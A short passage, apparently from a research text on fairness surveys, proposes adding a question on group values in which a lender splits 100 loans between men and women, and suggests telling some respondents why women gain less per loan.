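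None of these surveys included a question about group values. A researcher could add one using the example of the lender with only 100 loans to divide between men and women, where women gain less from each loan than men. Respondents would choose between giving all the loans to men, splitting them evenly and giving 60 to women, after seeing the average salaries and gains under each option. The researcher could also tell some respondents why women gain less, because people may answer differently if they blame employers than if they think the difference comes from women's own choices.
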